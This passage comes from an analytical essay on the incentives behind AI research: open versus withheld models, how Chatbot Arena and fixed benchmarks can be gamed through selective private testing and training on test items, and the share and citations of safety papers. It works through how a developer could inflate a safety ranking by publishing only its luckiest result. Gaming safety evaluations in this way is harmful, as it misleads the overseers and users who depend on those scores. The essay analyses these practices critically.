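Merton described the norm behind this view in 1942 and called it communism, meaning that scientists own their findings in common. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, quotes him as limiting a scientist's claim on her discovery to "recognition and esteem". Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, cite surveys in which up to 95 percent of scientists endorsed the norm. Fewer consistently follow it, and sharing drops steeply when the material is too minor or too detailed to publish.

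The priority rule gives scientists a reason to publish quickly, but also to keep quiet until they have got everything they can out of a result. The physicists Schawlow and Townes published the theory behind the laser before anyone had built one. They seem to have lost the race to build it partly because their paper spurred on other teams.

Strevens thinks scientists share unfinished work because of something like a social contract. Each would rather keep her own work secret, but they all do better if everyone shares than if nobody does. In his model, sharing makes every team more likely to succeed without changing which team is likely to win. The contract no longer holds if sharing speeds up some teams more than others, because a team that expects to lose its lead would rather keep its work secret.

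Heesen argues that scientists often need no contract, because they can claim credit for each publishable step. Suppose that two equally fast scientists are working on a project with two steps, and one of them has just finished the first. If she publishes, she takes the credit for it, and they race for the second step on equal terms. If she hides her result, she gets a head start and may collect the credit for both steps. But her rival may finish the first step in the meantime and publish it. If the rival would publish, she does better to publish too whenever

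*C*₁/*T*₁ > ½ × *C*₂/*T*₂,

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the credit for each step and *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the times that one scientist can expect to spend on them.

Suppose each step is worth 16 units of credit. If the steps take equally long and both scientists publish, each can expect 16 units. A scientist who hides her first step while the other publishes can expect only 14. If the second step takes a third as long as the first, she can expect 17 by hiding it. Both scientists then hide their work and expect 16 each, as before, but the project takes longer because they duplicate the first step.

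Heesen proves a more general result for any number of steps and scientists, who may differ in speed. If credit per unit of expected time never rises from one step to a later one, scientists who want as much credit as possible will publish every step as soon as they finish it. This roughly describes a doctoral student who gets a paper out of each step, but not a frontier lab, because most of its income comes from the finished product. Heesen's model therefore predicts that labs will become secretive as their products become valuable, and the largest companies did start to restrict publication as the market for their AI models grew.

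Heesen's model also suggests who will resent secrecy. When sharing is the best policy, a scientist who hides a result helps her direct rivals but makes people on neighbouring projects wait longer to build on it. This could make it harder for restraint to earn prestige, because withholding a machine-learning model inconveniences those who hoped to use it, and they may include many of the peers whose regard its developer wants.

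### Secrecy as a disqualification

Bright and Heesen go further and treat sharing as what makes research scientific. A study can be careless or wrong and still belong to science, because other people can examine it and find the mistake. An alchemist who kept his journals secret was not doing science, however good his results. For the same reason, they do not count much of drug companies' in-house research as properly scientific. By that standard, an AI company that announces a remarkable score but lets nobody examine the model is advertising rather than contributing to science.

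Bright and Heesen admit that they chose this criterion partly because it lets them criticise commercial research, and they do not claim to have a conclusive argument for it. Some of their examples also support a narrower conclusion, that companies should not hide evidence against their own products. Companies that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking did harm by hiding such evidence. The equivalent in AI would be a lab that hid bad safety test results, and it could remedy this by publishing the results without releasing the model to everyone.

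Another complaint is about fairness. An essay in Nautilus points out that companies learn and profit from academic findings, while academics often cannot learn from companies. The essay favours requiring companies to share some of their research, but concedes that this might give them less reason to do research.

Yann LeCun, a neural-network pioneer who spent many years at Meta, is among the best-known defenders of openness in AI. According to Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong*, he considers open source essential to innovation in business and academic research, and to countries that want technological independence. His company, AMI Labs, launched in January 2026 and says it will publish its findings and release substantial parts of its code. VKTR calls the promise notable but expects it to be tested.

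LeCun also distrusts warnings about danger. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) introduces a transcript of LeCun's speech at the UN's Open Source Week and summarises him as saying that fears about AI are exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from such regulation, but their warnings could still be true, and people who build open models have their own reasons to play down the danger.

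### How sharing spread through the conferences

Openness has a practical advantage in machine learning, where small differences in software or hardware can change a result. In one small replication study, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of 15 that shared data alone.

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, measured how common sharing has become in 56,800 papers from the main programmes of AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS between 2014 and 2024. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to answer set questions about each paper, such as whether it linked to its code. They refined the questions on 400 papers already labelled by hand, then checked the model's answers on 160 papers drawn at random. Its answers about code were correct for 93 percent of those papers.

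The table covers the 52,328 papers that reported empirical work.

| What the authors shared | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 13% | 69% |
| Data (or used a public dataset) | 68% | 91% |
| Both | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |

Formal rules seem to have had little to do with the change. Between 2019 and 2023, four of the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, and ICLR invited authors to include an optional reproducibility statement. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast seven practices, including sharing code and describing hardware, were spreading at each conference before and after these measures. Only 15 of the 35 trends were steeper afterwards, which is no better than chance. Hardware descriptions were the exception, spreading faster at all five conferences.

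So a habit that takes authors extra work became normal across a large field in about a decade, apparently without much help from rules. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes caution could spread the same way. But sharing code may bring a researcher users and collaborators, which withholding a model does not. Coakley and colleagues did not track citations, so their data cannot show whether sharing increases them.

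The figures probably make the field look slightly more open than it is, because a paper counted as sharing code if it mentioned a link, whether or not the link worked or the code was complete. Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of papers others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 percent, but this estimate relies on success rates from just 22 replications.

Companies' papers have become more thorough too. Since 2018, papers with at least one author from industry have documented more of the seven practices than purely academic papers, but academic papers were still more likely to share code at all five conferences in 2024. Industry's share of papers has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021, and Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly what no longer gives them a competitive edge. If so, the conferences look more open partly because companies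 don't submit the work they most want to keep secret.

### What an open release pays its maker

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek, describes openness as a matter of honour. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he called open source more of a cultural behaviour than a commercial one and said it earned his company respect. In Asia Business Daily's translation, in *"Stop Fare Evasion Now," Criticized by China*, he calls it "an additional honor". He also said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, because rivals soon catch up even with closed companies.

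If Liang is right that a lab loses nothing by being open, openness is weak evidence of the lab's generosity. It can still be strong evidence of the lab's skill, because anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and check whether it is as good as its maker claims.

An open release also leaves a public record of its success. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows how often people download each model and which other models they have built from it. This record works much like citations, and a good technical paper can add real ones. When DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024, its paper described a design that cut one kind of memory use to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. According to ChinaTalk, a former OpenAI employee praised the paper and used its training setup for his own models.

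Liang believes openness helps attract staff because engineers enjoy seeing others follow their work. He said his team consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students, and that nobody on the V2 team had come back from a job or degree abroad. This fits his theory, though young engineers may have joined for other reasons, such as the lab's ample funding and supply of chips.

DeepSeek also attracts paying customers, even though they could get the model for free. According to leaked minutes discussed in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors at a 2026 meeting that business customers were DeepSeek's largest source of revenue and might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars that year. DeepSeek earns nothing when a company runs the model on its own computers, so ChinaTalk infers that these customers pay DeepSeek to run it for them.

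A developer who withholds a model altogether gives up nearly all of these rewards. DeepSeek could also afford to put honour before income in its early years, because Liang's hedge fund paid for everything. ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of very advanced AI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Investors may not have asked about them, but a lab can still win a great deal of admiration for openness without saying anything about safety.

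### Methods, code and weights

People call a release open when it contains a method, code, weights or all three, but these give away very different things. A reader who learns a method from a paper still has to write the program, gather the data and pay for the computing. Code saves her the programming. Weights are the finished product, which she can run the same day if she has the hardware.

Researchers cannot take back a published method, but only releasing a model's weights gives others a working system that its maker cannot recall. If the maker later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can only offer a corrected version, and anyone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old one.

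The distinction matters most for large models, which few people can afford to train. If a student can retrain a small model in an afternoon from its code and data, withholding the weights protects nobody. Code can also be dangerous on its own, such as a program that breaks into computers.

The main reply to the case for openness is that Merton's norm concerned findings, not model weights. People can misuse a finding, but they usually have to build something from it first. Weights are already a tool, and many people who download them have no interest in checking scientific results. Heesen's theorem explains why scientists would share a result for credit, but it does not show that sharing does more good than harm.

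Defenders of openness can answer that some of the most useful checking requires a model's weights. Interpretability researchers have to examine the numbers inside a model, but they can usually see only the answers from a hosted version. Researchers who want to repeat an experiment next year need the same model, which the company may have changed or retired by then. Much of this work is safety research, and without open weights a good deal of it could happen only inside the companies or with their permission.

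Staged access is a common compromise. The developer lets in a few users first and admits more if nothing goes wrong, or releases a small version before a large one, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Critics object that this lets a powerful company decide for itself what counts as dangerous and who may examine the model, so it could admit friendly researchers and keep out hostile ones. The delay may also protect the company's profits, in which case peers who admire its caution are rewarding it for something it wanted to do anyway.

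This is a good reason to want outside judges, but it doesn't make release the neutral choice. A developer who publishes weights has also judged the danger alone, on behalf of everyone the model might harm, and she can't reverse the decision if she is wrong.

### What both sides could honour

Open science already allows some withholding. Coakley and colleagues consider fully open data neither realistic nor desirable, because some data are private or confidential. They would make sharing the default and ask anyone who cannot share to say why. A medical researcher who keeps her patients' records private probably loses no standing, since her colleagues know the reason and would do the same. A developer who withholds a model's weights could try to earn similar treatment by publishing her safety tests, explaining what harm she fears, and letting outsiders examine the model. Her explanation would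 be more convincing if she had no say in choosing the outsiders and if some of them had doubted the danger beforehand.

Safety findings should be easier to share than capability findings. In Strevens's model, a team is tempted to withhold a finding when sharing it would help rivals overtake them. A better method for detecting deceptive model outputs seldom helps rivals do so, so competing labs could share such methods while keeping secret the ones that make their models more capable. A lab may still want to keep a safeguard to itself if it also makes a product much more useful.

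Heesen suggests giving credit for small contributions and crucial details that scientists now have little reason to share. In AI, these might include the questions in a safety test or a record of safeguards that failed. People who believe in openness and people who are glad that a lab withheld its model weights could both admire the lab for publishing such details.

Scientists have also found ways to claim credit for a result before revealing it. In 1610, as Heesen recounts, Galileo announced his observation of Saturn as an anagram, which established his priority without helping his rivals. A developer could similarly leave a dated description of a dangerous result with a trusted institution, which would open it once defences were ready. She could then prove she was first, which would remove part of the penalty for waiting. But nobody can check or build on a sealed result, so people who value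 openness would have little reason to honour her until it was opened.

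## What leaderboards reward and how they are gamed

Most of the best-known rankings of AI models compare how well they do tasks, but this seems to be only limited evidence that standing follows capability. A ranking shows only what somebody chose to measure. Researchers might ignore it when they decide whom to admire, and a model might reach the top without being the most capable.

### How a ranking works

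When a benchmark covers many subjects, many leaderboard designers combine the scores with a plain average. Others use the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats in each subject, averaged across subjects. Under this method, beating a rival by a wide margin counts no more than beating it narrowly.

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor types whatever she likes, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would flatter a model that happened to face weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a positive number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, then

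*P*(A beats B) = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

A model's chance of winning is therefore its share of the pair's combined strength. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A wins two-thirds of its votes against B, and B wins two-thirds against C, then strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit, and the formula predicts that A would win four-fifths of its votes against C, even if no one has compared the two. The Arena converts these strengths into scores. On its scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of votes, and a lead of 15 points about 52 percent.

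The prediction about A and C can fail if visitors' requests change between matches, since a model that wins at conversation in English may lose at mathematics in Russian. The method also requires a chain of opponents linking every pair of models, and votes that fairly sample how each model performs.

### What the most cited papers valued

Before such rankings of chatbots existed, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, looked for the field's values in the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion line by line and noted every property that a sentence presented as desirable. They began with seven ethical principles and user rights that they hoped to find, and added other values as they found them.

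Performance appeared in 96 of the 100 papers, generalisation (working on new data) in 89, and building on past work in 88. Quantitative evidence, efficiency and novelty were also common. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only one discussed how its work might do harm, and only one other mentioned the possibility. About two-thirds mentioned no social need that the work might serve.

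Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper contained, but agreed more closely about whether it discussed harm. The bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Birhane and colleagues chose highly cited papers because citations show what the community amplifies, but they read no obscure ones. If 96 percent of uncited papers also boast about performance, then boasting is a requirement for publication and earns nobody extra regard. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, the year before NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so the figure for harm is best treated as a historical baseline.

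*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest thing to a later replication, though it is much larger and shallower. It used word lists to search 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022 for ten values. Computer vision and other AI subfields stressed performance, generalisability and novelty, while older fields such as operating systems stressed efficiency and performance. Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade, which may only mean that authors learned to advertise their work better. Safety was not one of the ten, although fairness, privacy and ethics together made up one category. Birhane and colleagues had warned that automatic methods find the values that are easy to spot and miss subtler ones. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether papers that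 express a particular value receive more citations, which would be the most useful thing to know here.

### A field with one way of winning

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, used interviews and computational analyses to explain how AI research came to focus on ever-larger deep learning models. They trace this "epistemic monoculture", a field in which nearly everyone seeks knowledge in the same way, to the rise of benchmarking. They credit it with great achievements but also argue that it stopped AI from overcoming old weaknesses, including models that nobody can explain and ethical harms.

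*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, quotes the argument that if only state-of-the-art accuracy earns high-status publications, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Developers can raise a deep learning model's score fairly reliably by making the model bigger. Rival approaches such as support vector machines had no similarly dependable way to raise scores, and faded quickly after about 2014.

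The alternative methods may have faded because they were worse. A field that drops inferior methods looks much like one that has stopped considering alternatives, and benchmarks may have helped researchers tell good methods from bad. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* defends benchmarks on their record. Machine-learning researchers put test questions on the internet, although statisticians advised locking them away. The benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". This is a good defence of using benchmarks to improve what they measure, but it doesn't help researchers whose work falls outside them.

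A researcher may also lack the money to compete. Diaz-Rodriguez describes a "complexity premium", in which referees take large models and elaborate training as signs of depth.

A benchmark culture could narrow safety research too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* gives accuracy and safety as examples of the few values such a culture might put first. If referees demanded the best safety score, researchers would be just as reluctant to try anything new.

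### Choosing the best of many entries

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. They disclosed this, but it is still a reason to read the reply from the Arena's operators as carefully as the paper's accusations.

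"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on Chatbot Arena, found that developers could enter several private versions of a model, see how each scored, and release only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had ten over three months, and no academic lab had any.

Private testing can raise a score without improving a model. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions, and luck in the voting shifts each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top score will on average be about 15 points too high, because it belongs to the luckiest version. The table shows this average error for other numbers of entries.

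| Equally good versions entered | Expected error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The error grows quickly over the first few entries and slowly after that. It is also proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so halving that halves every number in the table.

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for a model with few votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, each plus or minus about 20 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, the standard deviation was about 11, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about one time in four. Four other models ranked between the two copies, even though a 17-point lead means winning only about 52 percent of votes. Many models have nearly the same score, so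 small errors can move a model several places in the ranking.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores lay within the expected noise. That was right, but a developer with many entries can exploit that noise. LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated the gain from private testing and put it at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between versions, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the arithmetic above, that implies a standard deviation of about 5 points.

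The error also shrinks as people vote on the released model, and it is roughly halved once half of the votes behind the score date from after the release. By then, though, the developer has already publicized the model's first-place ranking in the launch announcement.

LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is fair if the versions differ and if voters like what users need. Llama 4 showed that what voters like can differ from what users need. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena's operators said that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made that clearer. The model Meta released to the public was substantially different.

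Willison was disappointed that the operators' first replies did not address unpublished scores. If a company enters dozens of versions and most do badly, outsiders would learn something about the company from seeing the failures. Under the policy LMArena (2025) issued that September, a score stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes, and the operators keep a public list of retired models. Any developer may test several versions if the system has room. The operators still share private test results only with the developer, who can withdraw a version at any time.

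### Learning what the voters like

Developers also learn what visitors to the Arena ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models had received 30 percent between them. One reason is that the Arena showed some models far more often than others. A model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 percent of a day's votes, compared with at most 3.3 percent for one from the start-up Reka. LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

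The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data open models had received, mostly because they classified those models differently. Singh and colleagues counted models with open weights separately from those whose makers had released everything. Together, the two groups received 38.6 percent of the data, close to the operators' figure of 40.9 percent.

To find out how useful the data were, Singh's team trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. They then had another AI model compare each copy's answers to 500 difficult requests from Arena users with answers from a Meta model.

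| Arena material in training | Wins against Meta's model | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Wins more than doubled, but scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, fell slightly. The models had learned to please this kind of judge without becoming better informed. LMArena fairly pointed out that a fixed set of requests judged by an AI differs from the Arena, so the experiment does not show how many places a developer could gain there. Still, rankings on those 500 requests match the Arena's own very closely. Nearly a tenth of the requests that visitors made in December 2024 also reappeared a month later, identical or almost so, which makes one month's requests a useful guide to the next month's.

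### Training on the test

Developers can game a fixed benchmark more crudely, by training a model on the test questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer et al., 2026) treats this as a kind of election fraud. Each subject in the benchmark counts as a voter who ranks the models, and training on a subject counts as bribing that voter to put the developer's model first. The paper then calculates the fewest voters a developer would have to bribe.

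How much someone can gain by cheating in one subject depends on how the leaderboard combines subject scores. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average score across ten subjects, and the leader averages 75 while the cheat's model averages 70. Her model needs 50 more points in total to draw level. If it scores 40 in its worst subject, raising that to a perfect 100 adds 60 points and puts it in first place. If the leaderboard used the mean win rate instead, the same perfect score would move her model ahead of its rivals in only one subject out of ten.

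Gordienko and colleagues did this calculation for all 22 models on a real leaderboard for MMLU and all 4,507 on one for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. The table shows how many subjects or tasks the developer of a typical model would have to train on to come first.

| How the leaderboard picks its winner | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 16 | 13 |
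| Highest median score | 23 | 12 |
| At least matches each rival on half the subjects | 29 | 12 |
| Highest mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

Models near the top need less targeted training to reach first place. On MMLU, the developers of three of the 22 models could have taken first place under the plain average by training on five or fewer of the benchmark's subjects.

These are best cases for a cheater, because they assume that training on a subject produces a perfect score there and does no damage elsewhere. They show how vulnerable a leaderboard is to cheating, not how often people cheat. The mean win rate also has a drawback, because a model's rank can change when somebody adds or removes another model. Partly for that reason, the designers of one major leaderboard switched in 2025 to a mean score, which is easier to rig.

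### Why distrusted rankings still count

Gaming the rankings would bring nobody much standing if researchers knew all this and ignored them. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, all students or postdoctoral researchers, about how they choose language models. Seven knew that companies could game fixed benchmarks. Seven relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one put the share at 90 percent. They report that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, although their own tally records this attitude in only six interviews. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand.

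For publication, however, all three participants who worked on natural language processing reported that referees expected comparisons with state-of-the-art models. One called this "a tradition". Some referees had asked one researcher why he hadn't used a larger model, which his university could not afford to run. The participants who studied human-computer interaction, systems or privacy did not feel this pressure. Privacy researchers, for instance, persuade referees with formal proofs.

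A sample of eight people, recruited largely through one Canadian university, cannot show how common these experiences are, and one researcher did all the interviewing and coding. But the contrast makes sense. A researcher choosing a tool can ask a friend or try the model for an afternoon. A referee needs a standard that the author will also recognise, and a ranking provides one even if neither of them believes it. Authors who expect the demand run the comparison before anyone asks, so the next referee comes to expect it too. This is why Sadeghi and colleagues describe leaderboards as shared reference points.

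Leaderboards seem to reward capability, at least in the parts of the field that referees judge by scores. But the scores measure capability imperfectly, and being caught gaming them has consequences. One of the study's eight participants brought up Llama 4 as an example of manipulation, and the study reports no prompting.

### What a safety ranking would inherit

A safety ranking could also bring its winners status without everyone's trust if referees started asking for the score. But a company could game that ranking in the same ways as other leaderboards. Suppose it has ten versions of a model, each of which gives a dangerous answer to 5 percent of requests, and it tests each one on 400 requests. The luckiest version will typically fail on a little over 3 percent. By publishing only that result, the company could claim to have cut failures by about a third without having made anything safer.

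Users would be slow to notice an error in a safety ranking. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed tested models by hand, so they would soon notice if a model had ranked high on capability by luck. But a safety failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would almost never appear in such tests.

An average is also a poor way to summarise danger. A model that refuses to help with 23 kinds of attack but gives expert help with the 24th may score very well. Ranking models by their worst result would expose this weakness, but a single badly written test could then decide the order. Ranking them by user votes would probably be worse, since users who are refused are likely to vote for the other model's answer, even if the refusal protected someone else.

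Developers get no credit for restraint on these rankings. LMArena lists only models that the public can use, a sensible rule that stops companies from boasting about products nobody can check. But the rule also excludes any model that a developer withholds after finding it dangerous in private tests, however well it scored.

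## Whether safety papers earn acceptance, citations and prizes

Many safety papers now report scores, so referees who look for scores need not reject them. If academic credit penalised the topic, we would expect the leading conferences to have few safety papers, and those papers to draw few citations. Safety papers were scarce at these conferences until about 2023.

### How safety entered the main conferences

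A 2026 project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. The model put each paper in one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety. The 2026 figures cover only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS meets late in the year.

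| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (part) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) found a similar share, 6.4 percent, across ten conferences in 2025. They also used DeepSeek models, so the two counts could share some errors. But a model from a different family agreed with theirs on 98 percent of decisions about which papers to keep as possible safety or ethics work.

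The safety share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, probably in part because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave researchers a widely used system to attack and repair. Attacking a chatbot also costs far less than training one, so the topic may have suited academics who could not afford to compete on capability.

Most of the new authors did not come from the established safety community. The project searched the safety papers for ties to a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine papers had one. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did. Papers without a tie therefore account for about 85 percent of the growth. The search missed an estimated tenth of the ties, too few to change this conclusion, though the fixed list may also omit newer organisations.

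When researchers with no safety grant or safety employer write safety papers, it supports the view that safety can earn standing, because they presumably expect the topic to help their careers, or at least not to harm them. But they may also be following the rest of the field into language models, and some of the work may be ordinary capability research labelled as safety.

### The missing rejections

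A count of accepted papers is not enough to tell whether referees treat safety papers fairly, because it leaves out rejected papers. Suppose a conference accepts 25 percent of all submissions, and 8.3 percent of the accepted papers are about safety. If safety papers also made up 8.3 percent of submissions, referees accepted 25 percent of them too. If they made up 12 percent of submissions, referees accepted about 17 percent of them, and if they made up 6 percent, about 35 percent.

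ICLR publishes its rejected submissions and their reviews, so someone could calculate the actual acceptance rate for safety papers there. Without that figure, a mild penalty remains possible, but a severe one seems unlikely given the table, since authors would probably have noticed their rejections and moved to other topics.

Referees may also favor some kinds of safety work over others. Interpretability accounts for 657 of the 2,328 papers, followed by alignment training with 457, adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model) with 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 286. These four areas make up 73 percent of the total.

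Other topics barely appear. The project found only nine papers on control, which aims to keep a system from doing harm even if it tries to. It found five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, and three on biological risk. Much work on these topics appears in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which the project did not count. Some authors may never have submitted their work to a conference, so the low numbers do not show that referees dislike it.

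### Why another count finds 2 percent

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, tracks research far beyond the main conferences. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 percent of all AI research. The annual number grew 312 percent over the period.

ETO's figure looks much lower than the conferences' 8.3 percent, even though ETO defines safety more broadly. ETO counts any article mainly about making deployed AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias, explainability and the robustness of narrow systems such as image classifiers. The conference project put most of that work in other classes.

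Most of the gap between the conference share and ETO's figure comes from the years covered. Between 2019 and 2023, safety papers made up just under 1 percent of accepted papers at the three conferences. That is less than ETO's 2 percent, as expected from the conference count's narrower definition of safety. The conference share first passed ETO's figure in 2024.

ETO has since extended its data to 2024. It puts the American share of safety articles at 21 percent, which implies a world total of about 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety's share was about 3 percent. The conference share for those six years was 1.9 percent. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions improvements to the underlying database, so growth may not account for all of the rise from 2 to 3 percent.

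The choice of definition can matter even more within a single set of papers. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those from an earlier study that used a broader definition of safety. Of 1,882 papers labeled as safety in the earlier study, Silva and Oduro's model classified only 27 percent as safety, while 31 percent were classified as reliability and 32 percent as general machine learning. Any share quoted for safety research therefore needs an explanation of what it includes.

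### Whether safety articles attract more citations

In ETO's data to 2023, the average safety article had received 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article, so safety articles appear to have a citation advantage. The newer data show the same pattern within individual countries. The table compares safety articles with all AI articles for the five countries that published the most safety research, using ETO's figures for both.

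| Country | Safety share of AI articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 48.1 | 33.9 |
| China | 1.5% | 35.5 | 22.3 |
| Germany | 3.9% | 32.3 | 27.1 |
| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 37.8 | 34.2 |
| India | 1.2% | 13.0 | 11.4 |

Safety articles also averaged more citations in the four other countries for which ETO gives both figures. The gap is narrow in some countries, including Britain, where it is about 10 percent.

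Average citation counts can mislead because a small share of articles receives most of the citations. In the American data, 1,643 safety articles were among the world's most cited tenth for their year. They made up 14 percent of American safety articles but received 68 percent of the citations. The remaining safety articles averaged about 18 citations each, compared with about 11 for American AI articles in general after the same exclusion. This comparison slightly favors safety because it excludes a larger share of the general articles, but safety's advantage does not seem to depend entirely on a few highly cited articles.

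Age matters too, since citations take years to build up and the many young articles in a fast-growing field lower its average. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which used data for 2017 to 2022, gave an average of 33 citations per safety article. A year later, after a large batch of new work, the safety average had fallen to 28, while the average for AI stayed at 16. The safety average therefore probably understates how well cited safety articles are for their age.

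The breadth of both categories, however, favours safety papers in this comparison. "AI research" includes applications in many other fields, and about a tenth of it is medical. An article that uses a standard method to read one hospital's scans may interest few people outside that specialty. ETO's safety category leans towards general methods that many researchers can use, such as techniques for explaining a model's decisions. It would be fairer to compare safety papers with capability papers from the same conference and year.

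The citation advantage of safety articles largely disappears when they are compared with AI articles in general from the same company, a comparison that removes some of the difference between authors. Of the nine companies on both of ETO's lists, four had more citations per article for safety than for AI in general, and five had fewer. Google's safety articles averaged about 200 citations, against 169 for its AI articles in general. Meta's averaged 71 against 112, and Nvidia's 61 against 103. Some of these averages rest on only about a hundred safety articles, and one highly cited capability paper can raise a company's general average. Still, part of the overall advantage may come from the kind of institution that does safety research. The data show no general citation penalty for safety work, but they are weak evidence that a particular researcher would earn more credit by choosing it.

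### Whose safety concerns gain recognition

Much research on harm from AI is called AI ethics, which covers topics such as discrimination, privacy and unaccountable decisions. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics stayed at 5 to 7 percent of accepted papers between 2020 and 2025, while safety rose from 0.5 to 6.4 percent and overtook it. At the machine-learning and language-processing conferences alone, there were 1,255 safety papers and 836 ethics papers in 2025.

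Safety and ethics papers rely on different kinds of evidence. Silva and Oduro found that 94 percent of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69 percent of ethics papers. About 1 percent of safety papers studied people, compared with 10 percent of ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts. Safety research seems to have succeeded at these conferences partly by taking a form already favored there, as Hendrycks hoped it would.

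Silva and Oduro are most concerned with racial harm. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Of the 254 papers on race in the whole collection, 55 percent appeared at three ethics conferences, which published only 2.5 percent of the collection. Several papers found that safety measures such as toxic-language filters harm speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem rather than a safety problem.

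Some of this follows from Silva and Oduro's definitions, which put most work on social bias in the ethics class. They acknowledge this and rely more on where papers appeared and how each paper's authors described the harm. Those figures do not depend on the class labels, but they cannot show whether machine-learning referees rejected papers about race or researchers preferred an audience that knew the subject.

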